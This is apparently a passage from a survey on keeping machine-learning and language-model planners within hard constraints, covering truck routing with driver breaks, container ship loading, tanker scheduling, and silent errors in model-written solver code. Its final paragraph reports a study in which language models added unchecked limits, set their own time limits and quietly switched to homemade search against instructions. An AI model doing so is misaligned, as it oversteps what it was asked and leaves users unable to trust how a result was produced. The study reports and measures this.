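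Here cᵣ is the cost of route r, and xᵣ is 1 if the plan uses that route and 0 if it doesn't. aᵢᵣ is 1 if route r visits customer i and 0 otherwise, so the condition means that exactly one truck visits each customer. The master problem has no constraints on breaks or driving hours, so the plan is legal only because every route in the list is already legal.

We can show the steps by adding a farm to the example. The farm is two hours from the depot, an hour and a half from the yard and three hours from the factory, and it accepts deliveries at any time. The yard closes at 10:00, so a truck that goes to the factory first can't serve the yard. Drivers unload their own trucks. No single truck can serve all three customers, because every order of visits misses a closing time. The aim is to minimize the number of hours driven.

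| Route | Hours of driving | Legal | Hours minus the first prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard only | 6 | yes | 0 |
| Factory only | 8 | yes | 0 |
| Farm only | 4 | yes | 0 |
| Yard and farm | 6.5 | yes | −3.5 |
| Factory and farm | 9 | yes | −3 |
| Yard and factory | 9 | no | −5 |

The master problem starts with a short list of routes, here one truck for each customer, which take 18 hours in total. The solver then calculates a value for each customer, roughly the hours the fleet would save if that customer cancelled. The first values are 6 hours for the yard, 8 for the factory and 4 for the farm.

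The next subproblem is to find a legal route that takes fewer hours than the sum of its customers' prices. The best one goes to the yard and the farm, taking 6.5 hours against a price total of 10. The route to the yard and the factory would look even better, but the compulsory break rules it out.

The solver adds the new route to the list and solves the master problem again. The best plan now sends one truck to the yard and the farm and another to the factory, for 14.5 hours in total. The prices can now be 6 for the yard, 8 for the factory and 0.5 for the farm. The only legal route not yet on the list, factory and farm, takes 9 hours, but the prices of its two stops add up to only 8.5. Adding it would save nothing, so the search stops.

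We can also use the prices to prove that the plan is the best. Every legal route takes at least as many hours as the sum of its customers' prices, and the three prices add up to 14.5, so no legal plan can take less than 14.5 hours. If the subproblem had ignored the break, it would have returned the route that visits the yard and the factory. The final plan would then have taken 13 hours, but the truck would have reached the factory 15 minutes late.

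In larger problems, the proof usually needs more work. To calculate prices, the solver allows fractions of routes in the master problem, such as half of one route and half of another. Trucks can't drive half a route, so the resulting total is a lower bound. No legal plan can cost less, but the best one may cost more. An exact method then divides the problem into cases, for example with and without a direct trip from the yard to the farm, and generates routes for each case until it finds a complete plan that provably can't be improved.

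### Keeping the subproblem legal

The subproblem usually takes most of the computing time. *Enhancing Column Generation by a Machine-Learning-Based Pricing Heuristic for Graph Coloring* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as often NP-hard and as a bottleneck of the whole method. For trucks, the usual technique is to extend partial routes one customer at a time, updating the counts at each step. Van Woensel (2014) tracks the time since the last break as well as the usual quantities, such as the load. When an extension would exceed a limit, the program either inserts a break or drops that partial route.

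The program also drops any partial route that is no better than another ending at the same customer. The route it keeps must cost no more, be no later, have no more hours on any count, and still be able to visit every customer the other could. Tracking driving hours means fewer routes can be dropped. If one truck leaves the yard at 09:30 with three hours on the count and another leaves at 09:45 with none, the first is earlier but the second has more driving time left. The program has to keep both, so the number of partial routes can grow very quickly. Tilk and Goel, in *Bidirectional labeling for solving vehicle routing and truck driver scheduling problems*, reduce the computation by building partial routes from both ends of the trip and joining them.

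Some methods simplify the placing of breaks instead. Goel and Irnich, in *An Exact Method for Vehicle Routing and Truck Driver Scheduling Problems*, trace the use of column generation under hours-of-service rules to Xu and colleagues in 2003, who used a heuristic to place drivers' rests. Such a heuristic can miss a legal schedule and discard a good route. But it can't let an illegal route through if it accepts only routes for which it has found a legal schedule.

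### Where a trained model can enter

A trained model can take over several steps of column generation, and the risk depends on the step. In *Machine-Learning–Based Column Selection for Column Generation* (Morabit, Desaulniers and Lodi, 2021), the subproblem produces a batch of routes and the model picks which ones enter the master problem, which is faster to solve with fewer routes. The approach worked on routes with time windows and on combined schedules for vehicles and crews. *Enhancing Column Generation by Reinforcement Learning-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Vehicle Routing* (2023) trains a model by trial and error to guide the search for new columns. In its tests on bus drivers' schedules, each column is a schedule that already meets the limits on working hours and leaves drivers enough time between trips. *Beyond Decoupled Decisions* (2026) trains one system to choose how partial routes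 grow and to select finished routes.

In the three-customer example, if the model wrongly discarded the route to the yard and the farm, the best remaining plan would send one truck to the factory and the farm and another to the yard. That plan is legal but takes 15 hours instead of 14.5, about 3 per cent more. If the model discarded both shared routes, the total would return to 18 hours. The model could also discard every route to a customer, which the program can prevent by always keeping the single-customer routes.

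Replacing the legal test with a prediction creates a different risk, because illegal routes can enter the plan. A model trained on past routes to estimate whether a trip is legal might accept the route to the yard and the factory because its nine hours of driving look legal. The master problem would then choose that route because it is cheap. Cheap illegal routes are generally the ones it is most likely to pick, so even a small error rate in the prediction could do a lot of damage.

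### The Nottingham tests

*Rapid re-optimization via learning-enhanced column generation for vehicle routing* (2026) adds a machine-learning heuristic to a column generation method for planning truck routes with driver breaks. The method is meant for replanning after sudden changes in demand, such as an urgent order that arrives after the day's plan is ready. The researchers tested it under both the Regulation and the Directive, on one set of synthetic problems and one set based on real data.

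Adding the prediction cut the method's running time by more than 96 per cent, to seconds. The routes cost less than 2 per cent more, and the final plans were 2.7 per cent above the estimated lower bound. The slower version can't have reached the bound either, because a difference of less than 2 per cent doesn't account for the whole gap. The master problem's total is a true lower bound only once solving the subproblem has proved that no better legal route exists, so a method that stops early gives only an estimate.

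For a fleet that spends 50,000 euros a day on its routes, an extra 2 per cent is 1,000 euros. That is not worth paying overnight, when the slower method has hours to run, but it may be at ten in the morning, when trucks are waiting at the gate.

The study trades time against cost. As long as every route passes the break rules before it enters the master problem, a bad prediction can only make the plan costlier. This test is quick because the 2025 method can place legal breaks in a single finished route and also works inside column generation. If a high rating from the model let a route skip the test, a bad prediction could also put an illegal route into the plan. A firm can guard against both problems by running the finished plan through a separate checker.

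Planners can also gain speed without a trained model. Kletzander, Mannelli Mazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Column Generation and Large Neighborhood Search for Bus Driver Scheduling*, plan shifts under strict legal break rules. Their program repeatedly removes part of a plan and rebuilds it with column generation, storing the shifts it finds for later use. It solved small problems exactly and came close to a known lower bound on mid-sized ones. Bus shifts and truck routes are different problems, so these results don't show whether planning with or without a trained model is better for trucks.

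### Driving hours as a penalty

The route-building networks in the previous section learned from penalties instead, but they dealt with time windows and draft limits, which have no count that resets after a break, as driving hours do. The 2024 formula from Bi and colleagues shows what could go wrong if penalties were used for driving hours.

With times in hours and a penalty weight of 1, the 13-hour plan that reaches the factory 15 minutes late scores 13 for driving time, 0.25 for lateness and 1 for its one broken limit, or 14.25 in total. The best legal plan scores worse, at 14.5, so training would push the network towards the illegal one. A much heavier penalty, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, would put the legal plan ahead. Column generation needs no such weight, because the late route is never added to the list.

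Dead ends matter less for a fleet than for a single ship, so a program could follow the counts and rule out any next stop that the driver can't legally reach before closing time. The main remaining danger would be a plan that needs more trucks or drivers than the firm has.

### Delays after departure

A plan that is legal at 06:00 may no longer be legal by mid-morning. Suppose a driver leaves at 06:00 for a customer four and a quarter hours away, planning to arrive at 10:15 and take the break while the customer's staff unload. If traffic adds 15 minutes, the driver arrives at 10:30, having driven for exactly the four and a half hours allowed. If it adds 30 minutes, the driver reaches that limit 15 minutes away from the customer, has to stop until 11:15, and arrives at 11:30, 75 minutes late.

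The Regulation's exceptions do not allow the driver in the example to carry on to the customer just to make the delivery on time. Drivers may exceed the limits to reach a suitable stopping place when the safety of people, the vehicle or its load requires it. Since 2020, in exceptional circumstances, they may also drive up to one hour longer to get home or to their base for a weekly rest, or up to two hours longer for a regular weekly rest. The European Commission's examples of such circumstances include bad weather, congestion and delays at loading points. Drivers have to record the reason and make up the extra time with rest by the end of the third week after. The 45-minute break and the 90-hour limit still apply.

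American drivers can extend both the 11-hour and the 14-hour limit by up to two hours in adverse driving conditions. Since 2020, the exception can rest on what the driver, and not only the dispatcher, learns about the conditions after dispatch. A firm whose software had predicted a snowstorm would probably find it harder to use the exception. In either system, a planner can't plan a route that depends on an exception meant for unforeseen conditions.

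Waiting at a customer's gate also uses up legal time. Under the Directive, waiting counts as work if the driver has to stay at the vehicle and doesn't know in advance how long the wait will be, so a planner that books such a wait as rest is using a wrong input. In the United States, a wait counts against the 14-hour window even if the driver is off duty. An off-duty wait is excluded only if it lasts at least two hours and the driver pairs it with at least seven hours in the sleeper berth, for a total of at least ten hours.

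A planner can leave some slack, for example by never scheduling more than four hours of driving before a break, but the fleet then loses some capacity even on days when traffic is light. The alternative is to replan during the day, and a method that takes seconds is most useful for this. The new plan has to start from the hours recorded on each driver's tachograph, because routes left over from the morning's calculation may no longer be legal for the drivers who would have to finish them.

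The American rules may soon vary from driver to driver as well. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes two trials planned for 2027. One would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock, and the other would give them more ways to split their rest in the sleeper berth. According to Garner-Bunch's *Rethinking the clock* (2026), FMCSA published notices in October about the data it wants to collect from participating drivers. During the trials, two drivers on the same route could have different legal limits, so a checker would need data on who had joined.

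## Loading and scheduling cargo ships: correcting the network's output or leaving the last word to a solver

Column generation keeps truck plans legal by allowing only routes that follow the rules. Researchers working on cargo ships have tried two other ways to keep a trained model within hard constraints. In one, a network proposes how to load a container ship, and a short calculation moves the proposal back towards the limits it breaks. In the other, a trained model only picks which part of a shipping schedule to rework, and an exact solver reworks it.

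### Loading a container ship

Container ship planners often find out how much cargo is waiting at the next port only a few hours before the ship arrives. They usually work in two stages. In master stowage planning, they decide how many containers of each kind go into each part of the ship. In slot planning, they then assign each container an exact position.

A master plan can't load more containers than are waiting, or put more in any part of the ship than fit there. It must also keep the ship's centre of gravity within bounds, because a ship loaded too far forward sits deep at the bow, and one with too much weight high up can capsize. Within these limits, the planner tries to earn as much freight revenue as possible and avoid wasted crane work, such as lifting containers off a hatch cover to reach cargo in the hold below.

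The centre of gravity is the sum of each container's weight times its position, divided by the total weight. Multiplying by the total weight turns the limit into a linear one:

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − P)xᵢ ≤ 0,

where xᵢ is the number of containers in part i of the ship, wᵢ the weight of each, pᵢ the position of that part and P the furthest permitted centre of gravity. Containers beyond P count against the limit, and those short of P offset them. All the limits then fit the form Ax ≤ b, in which each row of the table A stands for one limit. The loads that keep every limit form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. It is convex, which means that any mixture of two permitted loads is also permitted.

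### Moving a proposal towards the limits

Van Twiller, Adulyasak and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping*, trained a network by trial and error to load a ship one cargo class at a time. A class combines a destination, a container size, a weight group and a type of customer. For each class, the network proposes how many containers to put in each part of the ship. If the proposal x breaks a limit, the program replaces it with

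x′ = x − η Aᵀ(Ax − b)₊

and repeats the step. The term (Ax − b)₊ lists by how much x exceeds each limit, with zero for limits it keeps. Multiplying by Aᵀ converts these excesses into a change in the number of containers in each part, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a ship has room for 1,000 containers and may not carry more on deck than below. The network's plan puts 600 below deck and 800 on deck, which is 400 too many in total and 200 too many on deck. With η = 0.25, the first step removes 0.25 × (400 − 200) = 50 containers from below deck and 0.25 × (400 + 200) = 150 from the deck.

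| Steps taken | Below deck | On deck | Over capacity | Too many on deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| 1 | 550 | 650 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 525 | 575 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 512.5 | 537.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 500.1 | 500.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The nearest permitted load is 500 and 500. Each step halves the distance to it, so the plan gets arbitrarily close but never reaches it. Ten steps are enough here because rounding down removes the remaining fraction of a container. With η = 0.01, however, the ship would still be 53 containers over capacity after 100 steps.

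Van Twiller and colleagues prove that if η is small enough, the sum of the squared excesses never rises from one step to the next. Because the limits are linear, the excess would shrink to zero over endless steps if a permitted load exists. But the program stops after a fixed number of steps or when the improvement becomes too small, so some excess may remain.

An exact projection avoids the remainder. A solver finds the load that minimizes ‖x′ − x‖² while keeping every limit, and in the example it returns 500 and 500 directly. But the solver is slow, and training needs millions of such corrections. Training also requires calculating how likely the network was to produce the corrected load. In the example, one step halves distances in both directions, which shrinks any region of proposals to a quarter of its area, so the program multiplies their probability density by four. An exact projection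 can move many proposals to the same corner of the polyhedron, and then this calculation no longer works.

Another reason to tolerate small violations during loading is that a batch of heavy containers in the stern may upset the balance until the next batch goes into the bow. A program that enforced every limit after each batch would rule out some loads that are fine once the ship is full.

### Tests on a small ship

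The tests used a ship that holds 1,000 twenty-foot containers on a voyage with four ports. Networks that learned the limits only from penalties produced no feasible plan for any of the 30 test problems. One of them earned 7.5 per cent more than a planner with perfect knowledge of future demand could, which is possible only by breaking the limits. When a repair step made its plans feasible, its profit fell by 42 per cent. All the networks with projection solved every problem, including 30 more with a different pattern of demand.

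Some of these networks had a simpler correction that covered only the available cargo and the space on board. Nothing corrected the ship's balance, yet all their plans were stable. The researchers explain that container ships generally become more stable as all their parts fill up. Expected demand in the tests was 110 per cent of capacity, so the ships were mostly full, and the results show little about whether projection would keep a half-empty ship within its stability limits.

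The main comparison was with stochastic programming, which builds a tree of possible demands at the coming ports and looks for the loads with the highest average profit. An earlier version of the paper reported that the learned planner made 25 to 42 per cent more profit than the stochastic program and took about 15 seconds, against two hours and 20 minutes. In the November 2026 version, the learned planner makes about 10 per cent less profit than the stochastic program and takes about five seconds, against 52 minutes. That version also adds an exact recovery step when the planner is in use, so the final plan no longer depends on the stepwise correction alone.

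### AI2STOW: a large ship and a limit that isn't convex

Van Twiller, Grbic and Jensen (2025), in *AI2STOW*, applied the method to a ship for 20,000 twenty-foot containers and added a rule that many real planners follow. All containers above and below a given hatch cover must be bound for the same port, so that cranes don't have to move other cargo out of the way. In each bay, the blocks on the left and right sides of the ship also share a destination, a pattern called paired block stowage.

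The rule that a block may hold containers for only one port is not convex. A block full of containers for Rotterdam or for Hamburg is legal, but a block with half of each is not. Correcting a plan in small steps works badly for such a rule. If the network proposed 50 containers for each port and the program gradually reduced the violation, measured for instance by the product of the two numbers, both numbers would shrink equally until the block was empty, which is legal but leaves the cargo behind.

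AI2STOW therefore uses masking for this rule, as the route builders do for ports. For each destination, the program permits only the blocks already in use for that destination and enough empty ones to hold the rest of its cargo. It picks the empty blocks at random, but mirrors the pattern between the front and back halves of the ship to help with balance. The network then decides how to fill the permitted blocks, and projection handles the remaining limits. The doctoral thesis *Learning and Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) shows that searching among valid block patterns is NP-hard, which helps explain why the program picks at random. The program makes several attempts at each problem and keeps the best.

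The researchers trained the network on four-port voyages and also tested it on longer ones, with 30 problems for each length.

| Correction of the finished proposal | Feasible, 4 ports (%) | Feasible, 5 ports (%) | Feasible, 6 ports (%) | Seconds, 4 ports | Seconds, 6 ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (penalties in training only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Stepwise | 86.67 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 39 |
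| Stepwise, tuned on 4 ports | 100 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 38 |
| Stepwise, then cut to capacity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 38 |
| Convex solver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 183 |

Stepwise correction made every plan feasible on four-port voyages but none on five-port voyages. The step size and stopping rule that suited four ports didn't suit five, because longer voyages change the size of the proposed loads. Profit alone would not have revealed the failure, since the infeasible five-port plans earned only 1.5 per cent less than the solver's plans.

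Reducing the load in each part of the ship to its capacity fixed all of the network's remaining violations almost instantly, so they must have been mainly about space. This leaves some cargo behind, and profit was 1.1 per cent below the solver's with four ports and 3.5 per cent below with six. For a voyage that takes weeks, waiting an extra two minutes for the solver is probably worth it.

AI2STOW also earned 20 to 25 per cent more than stochastic programming, but the comparison looks unequal. The network loads each port's cargo after it receives the demand there. The stochastic program, as its formulas are written, has to fix the load before the current port's demand is known, because the load must be the same in every scenario with the same demand up to the previous port. It therefore can't load more than the smallest demand among those scenarios. In the November 2026 version of the earlier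 paper, the stochastic program does receive the current port's demand, which is probably part of why the learned planner fell from ahead of it to behind it.

Stochastic programming scales poorly with voyage length. With 20 possible demands at each stage, a four-port voyage has 8,000 scenarios and a six-port voyage has 3.2 million. The researchers could not run it on five or six ports because it needed too much memory.

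The 100 per cent figures apply only to the limits in the model. The model leaves out dangerous goods, assumes enough power sockets for refrigerated containers everywhere and treats the ship as a box with equal space in each bay. It bounds the centre of gravity but not the bending forces on the hull. Any of these simplifications could let a master plan pass every check in the model but fail in slot planning or at the stability check before departure.

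### Which ship supplies which port

Maritime inventory routing is the problem of deciding which ship carries how much to which port, and when, so that no port's storage runs empty or overflows. Today's stock at a loading port is yesterday's stock plus production minus what ships load, and it must stay between a minimum and a maximum every day. Berths limit how many ships can load or unload at once.

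A gas terminal might have a tank that holds 300,000 cubic metres and now contains 100,000. It produces 40,000 a day, and each ship takes 160,000. The first ship can't fill up before day 2 and has to come by day 5, when the tank is full. The second has to come between day 6 and day 9. The receiving terminals also have windows, which depend on how fast their customers use gas, and a ship that misses one may be late for all its later ones.

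Sanghikian, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) write in *A Heuristic Algorithm Based on Beam Search and Iterated Local Search* that exact methods are nearly impractical for daily operations because planners have to recalculate many times. Even finding a first feasible schedule is hard. The standard benchmark they used avoids this difficulty by letting a port cover a shortage or clear a surplus with a chartered ship at a penalty price. This makes the limits on stock soft, so a schedule can look feasible even if no ship is available to charter on the day.

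### Reworking two ships at a time

Large neighbourhood search starts from a complete plan and has a solver replan part of it as well as it can. The search keeps the new plan if it is better, then moves on to another part. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Maritime Inventory Routing Optimization*, used this approach to schedule liquefied natural gas tankers over a year. In each round, the commercial solver Gurobi works out new schedules for two ships while all the others stay fixed.

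The choice of which two ships to reopen matters a great deal. Suppose ships A and B are both due at the terminal's only berth on day 5. Reopening A and B lets Gurobi move B to day 6. If B's customer can't accept a later delivery, it may be better to reopen B and C, so that C takes over the cargo. Reopening C and D would leave the clash in place. A fleet of 25 ships has 300 pairs. In one test problem, the search needed 188 rounds with random pairs but 25 when it tried every pair thoroughly before each choice.

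Trying every pair takes far too long for routine use, so the researchers trained a network to imitate a somewhat faster method that runs only the first stage of Gurobi's calculation for each pair. The network takes as input a graph of the ships, ports, tanks and contracts, with links between compatible ones, and gives every pair of ships a score. Its top choice matched that method's choice about 20 per cent of the time, and its top five included it about 80 per cent of the time. A poor choice wastes a round but can't make the schedule worse, since the search keeps the old one unless the new one is better.

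In principle, this design can rule out infeasible plans altogether. If the first plan is feasible and the solver treats every limit as hard, the old schedules of the two ships are always one permitted way to fill the gap, so no round can end with an illegal plan. The version by Chen and colleagues does not have this guarantee, because it starts from a schedule that may be infeasible. Its model lets a schedule break a limit i by an amount sᵢ, and the search tries to minimize the sum of these amounts:

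minimize Σ sᵢ, with sᵢ ≥ 0 for every limit i.

The schedule is feasible once the sum reaches zero. As with projection, the violations can only shrink, but the search may stop before they are gone.

### Results on 57 gas-shipping problems

The researchers generated 57 problems that resemble those of a large energy company, with 4 to 25 ships each. The typical problem had more than 600,000 yes-or-no decisions. In 37 of the problems, the only limits were on berths and contracts, such as a minimum number of deliveries per quarter. The other 20 also had limits on the stock in storage tanks. For these, the search first ignored the tanks, and Gurobi then tried to correct the whole schedule under all the limits.

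The best of the four trained networks led to a feasible schedule in all 37 problems without tanks. This took about 2.4 hours per problem on average, 40.48 per cent less than the four hours Gurobi took on its own. The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very slow problems. With tanks, the time fell by only 13.94 per cent, from about 34 hours to 29. In two of the 20 problems with tanks, the first phase ended with berth or contract limits still broken. With each of the other three networks, this happened in four to seven of the 57 problems.

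It is hard to say how much of the saving comes from the trained model. Chen and colleagues compared their method with Gurobi alone but did not report times for the same search with randomly chosen pairs of ships, so the two-ship search itself may account for much of the saving. Most of the 57 problems also supplied training data for the best network, and the reported times leave out training. For the problems with tanks, they report the total time for both phases but not how many of the final schedules were feasible.

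A handmade heuristic by Sanghikian and colleagues, which uses no trained model, improved the best known schedule for 19 of 72 public benchmark problems, though these have one loading port and simpler rules than the gas-shipping problems.

### What each method can guarantee

Projection with an exact solver guarantees a feasible load if the limits are convex and a permitted load exists at that step. The second condition can fail even when a workable plan for the whole voyage existed. If a ship unloads most of the cargo in its bow at one port, the rest may be out of balance, and there may be too little cargo waiting there to correct it. A better choice at an earlier port would have avoided this. Earlier choices can also leave a ship unable to enter a shallow port. Real ships can also correct their balance by shifting ballast water, which the model leaves out. The stepwise version of projection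 also needs a step size that suits the problem, and AI2STOW's no longer did when the number of ports rose from four to five.

In large neighbourhood search, the constraints can take any form the solver can handle. Solvers such as Gurobi are built for yes-or-no decisions, so a rule like one destination per block would be an ordinary constraint. The search needs a feasible plan to start from, which is hard to find in inventory routing. Without one, it can get stuck at a schedule that it can't improve by changing two ships.

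Both methods have difficulty with curved limits. A real ship's stability depends on its hull shape and how deep it sits, and neither effect is linear in the load. A planner can replace the curve with straight lines on its safe side, but this loses some cargo space. Otherwise, the solver needs a slower type of search, and the stepwise correction may stop at a load that still breaks the limit.

The methods also suit different time limits. Van Twiller and colleagues cite ten minutes as the longest a stowage planner can reasonably wait, and once trained, all versions of AI2STOW finish well within that. A search that takes between two hours and more than a day is acceptable for an annual gas schedule, but not for responding to a sudden tanker breakdown. Since the test problems differ so much, these times don't show which method would be faster on the same task.

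Neither method is reported to be in commercial use. Van Twiller and colleagues report no industrial deployment yet, and their tests and those of AI2STOW used simulated cargo. Two of the six researchers behind the gas-shipping study work for ExxonMobil, but they describe only experiments on generated problems, not use by the company. Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches. *An ML Driven Large Neighborhood Search Framework* (2025) proposes to apply learned neighbourhood search to stowage and test it on real voyages. A project listed by the IT University of Copenhagen, *Efficient Large Neighborhood Search for Container Vessel Stowage Planning*, was set to run until August 2026. Its purpose is to find out whether a trained model helps such a search.

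## Language models as planners: writing the plan, or writing the solver's model

In the truck and ship systems described so far, people wrote the limits in mathematical form and a trained model worked within them. A dispatcher can instead give a language model the limits in ordinary words. The model can answer with the route itself, or translate the request into constraints or code for conventional software to solve.

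### When the model writes the route

In *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, Shim and Wei (2026) had language models plan trips without running any code. Their simplest problem was one round trip through a set of cities. In two others, the trip lasted several days, and each day's route had to start and end in a given city, either the same one every day or a new one each day. A fourth group was a mix of problems with various other limits.

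For the first three types, the language model picks the matching template from a library, fills in the distances and limits, and writes a route. A verification step tests the route against each limit. If the route breaks one, the system tells the model which one, and the model tries again. Once a route passes, the model tries to shorten it over several rounds, and the system returns the best valid route. The fourth type has no templates, so the model writes its own statement of the problem and checks its routes against that.

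With the verification step, 95.38 per cent of GPT-4-Turbo's routes were valid over 800 runs, compared with 85.63 per cent without it. The shortening rounds cut the average route length by 5 to 9 per cent, depending on the type of problem. Most models struggled with problems of more than 15 to 20 cities, leaving cities out, visiting some twice or starting from the wrong place. The verification step still detected these errors, but the models could not reliably correct them.

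GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, so the limit of 20 cities is weak evidence about current models. *PlanningBench* tested newer ones on 467 planning tasks, including delivery rounds, trips, staff rotas and hiring plans. The models worked without tools, and each task had a checklist of conditions. The strongest, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, met 92.35 per cent of the conditions overall, but met every condition in only 63.17 per cent of the tasks.

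The two figures are compatible because a single error makes the whole plan fail. If a planner meets each condition with a probability of 92.35 per cent, independently of the others, it meets all of them about 62 per cent of the time when there are six and about 20 per cent of the time when there are 20. The actual decline was less steep, with GPT-5.4 solving 63.4 per cent of the tasks with two to six conditions and 40.0 per cent of those with 15 or more.

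Wrong calculations or assignments accounted for 65.5 per cent of the model's failures, and omitted conditions for 15.1 per cent. In another 11.3 per cent, the model failed to track how the plan had changed. Planners must do the same kind of tracking for driving hours. Some checklist items test whether the result is the best possible or the format is correct, so not every failed plan was infeasible. Another language model did the grading, which adds some error.

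### When the model translates the request

*LLMAP* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses on 1,000 requests for errands in 27 cities. In one version, the language model received a list of shops with their locations and opening hours and wrote the route. In the other, it only extracted the types of shop, any required order, the time limit and the traveller's preferences from the request, and an ordinary search algorithm then found the route.

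When Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, wrote the routes directly, 21.8 per cent of them broke opening hours, and they covered only 53 per cent of the errands. When the same model only extracted the details for the algorithm, no route broke opening hours and the routes covered 94 per cent of the errands, but they overran the traveller's time limit by 0.25 hours on average. The algorithm never overran a limit when it received the correct values, so the overruns must come from details the language model misread, which are wrong inputs in the sense of the first section.

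In LLMAP, people programmed the types of constraint in advance. *ARS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the constraints as well. Its Automatic Routing Solver works in four steps.

1. The language model reads the request and picks relevant examples from a small database. The database covers six constraints: vehicle capacity, maximum distance, time windows, pickups with deliveries, customers who must share a vehicle, and priority among customers. Each example consists of a description in words and a short program that tests whether a plan keeps the constraint. If none seems relevant, the model starts from a plain routing problem.
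2. The model adapts these programs to the request. The result is a checker that accepts or rejects a plan.
3. The model writes a scorer, which measures how badly a plan breaks the limits, for example by the number of minutes that vehicles arrive late.
4. A handmade heuristic searches for a good plan. It repeatedly removes some customers from the routes, puts them back elsewhere and tries smaller changes. If the current plan is feasible, a new one generally has to be feasible and shorter to replace it. If the current plan is infeasible, the search accepts any feasible plan or any plan with a lower score.

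The language model isn't used during the search, so it can't drop a customer from the plan at that stage. But any error it made in interpreting the problem is now in both the checker and the scorer.

The system wrote a correct program for 91.67 per cent of 48 common routing problems. It was also tested on 1,000 new problems, which combine 24 constraints in different ways. It succeeded on 73.2 per cent of those with up to three constraints and 46.8 per cent of those with more. The best of seven rival methods managed 15.6 per cent on the harder group. In that group, 11.8 per cent of the system's programs crashed, so about 41 per cent ran normally but failed the benchmark's test.

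None of the 24 constraints covers driving hours or breaks. The closest is a rule for electric vehicles that have to recharge on the way, which, like a break rule, resets a count partway through a route.

### A request that leaves out the break

The three-customer example from the section on trucks shows what can go wrong. Suppose the dispatcher types, "Deliver to the yard before 10:00, the factory before 12:00 and the farm at any time. Trucks can leave at 06:00, and drivers need 30 minutes to unload at each stop. Nobody may drive for more than nine hours. Keep the total driving time as low as possible."

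The language model translates every sentence correctly. It writes that each customer must be visited by one truck, adds the closing times, the unloading times and the nine-hour limit, and sets the objective to total driving time. An exact solver returns a plan in which one truck serves the yard and the factory and another serves the farm. The plan takes 13 hours of driving in total, and the solver proves that no plan meeting these constraints takes less.

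The request did not mention the compulsory 45-minute break, and the model did not add it. The first truck's driver therefore either breaks the law or finds the factory gate shut. The best legal plan still takes 14.5 hours.

Write F for the set of legal plans and F′ for the set of plans that the solver's model allows. Leaving out a rule can only enlarge the set, so F′ contains F, and

lowest cost in F′ ≤ lowest cost in F.

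The solver's proof covers F′, so it establishes that no legal plan takes less than 13 hours, but not that the 13-hour plan is legal. The inequality also means that leaving out rules makes plans look better. If the language model had dropped the nine-hour limit as well, the solver would have sent one truck to all three customers, with only 10 hours of driving. A firm that asked several language models for a plan and chose the one with the fewest hours would therefore tend to pick the one with the most missing rules.

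The dispatcher could add "Drivers must take their legal breaks", but the model could still get the rule wrong. The table shows what the solver would return.

| How the language model writes the break rule | Solver's answer |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 13 hours, factory reached too late |
| 45 minutes added at the end of every route | 13 hours, factory reached too late |
| The American rule, under which unloading counts as a break | 13 hours, factory reached too late |
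| No route may include more than 4.5 hours of driving | No feasible plan |
| Correctly | 14.5 hours |

Only the rule that is too strict causes a visible problem. The other three mistakes lead to the same plan and the same proof that it is the best.

### How often such errors stay silent

*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes visible errors, where the program crashes or the solver finds no feasible plan, from silent errors, where the program returns an answer to a different problem from the one in the request. In the paper's test on industrial problems, silent errors outnumbered visible ones. After three rounds of reviewing its own work, the language model had corrected 66.7 per cent of the visible errors and 21.4 per cent of the silent ones.

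These rates are rough because the tests used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, and the reported scores are consistent with a set of only 42 problems. But the difference arises because a crash produces a message that points to the fault and a missing break does not, which is also true for larger models. According to *Opt-Verifier* (2026), existing methods start debugging only when the code raises an error. *OptArgus* includes in its catalogue of errors a category for constraints that a request only implies, such as default business rules, which could easily include the driver's break.

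Zhou and colleagues trained a second model to spot silent errors by showing it pairs of correct and incorrect programs, including some they had deliberately broken. If the second model gives a program a low score, the system searches for a better one, going back to the basic modelling choices if necessary. This raised the share of correct answers on the industrial problems from 47.6 to 64.3 per cent. The system accepts a high-scoring program without searching, so any silent error the second model misses stays in the program. The researchers recommend that experts review generated models before use.

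*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured silent errors with larger models on 4,577 cases of 100 problems, including vehicle routing and bus driver scheduling. For each problem, each language model wrote one program that did the whole search in Python, one that stated the constraints in Python for OR-Tools, and one that stated them in MiniZinc, a constraint-modelling language, again with OR-Tools as the solver. The table gives the percentage of returned answers that failed verification.

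| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 39.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Python with OR-Tools | 16.1 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 11.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

Verification also rejected feasible but suboptimal answers, so the share of infeasible plans is lower than these figures. MiniZinc had the fewest wrong answers among those returned but also returned the fewest answers. Python with OR-Tools solved the most cases overall, about 70 per cent with GPT-5.3-Codex and 72 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

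Asking the models to make their programs fast did more harm than good. The median speed-up was at most 12 per cent, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 the share of cases that Python with OR-Tools solved fell from 43.9 to 36.5 per cent. One cause was that the models added their own limits to narrow the search without checking that they were valid. In the truck example, a model might guess that 14 hours of driving is enough and add this as a limit. The solver would then report that no plan exists, even if the break rule were written correctly. Wang and colleagues also had to forbid the models from setting their own time limits and from switching to a homemade search if OR-Tools was unavailable, because the models often did both. A firm using a program that switched in this way might not know which method had produced its plan.

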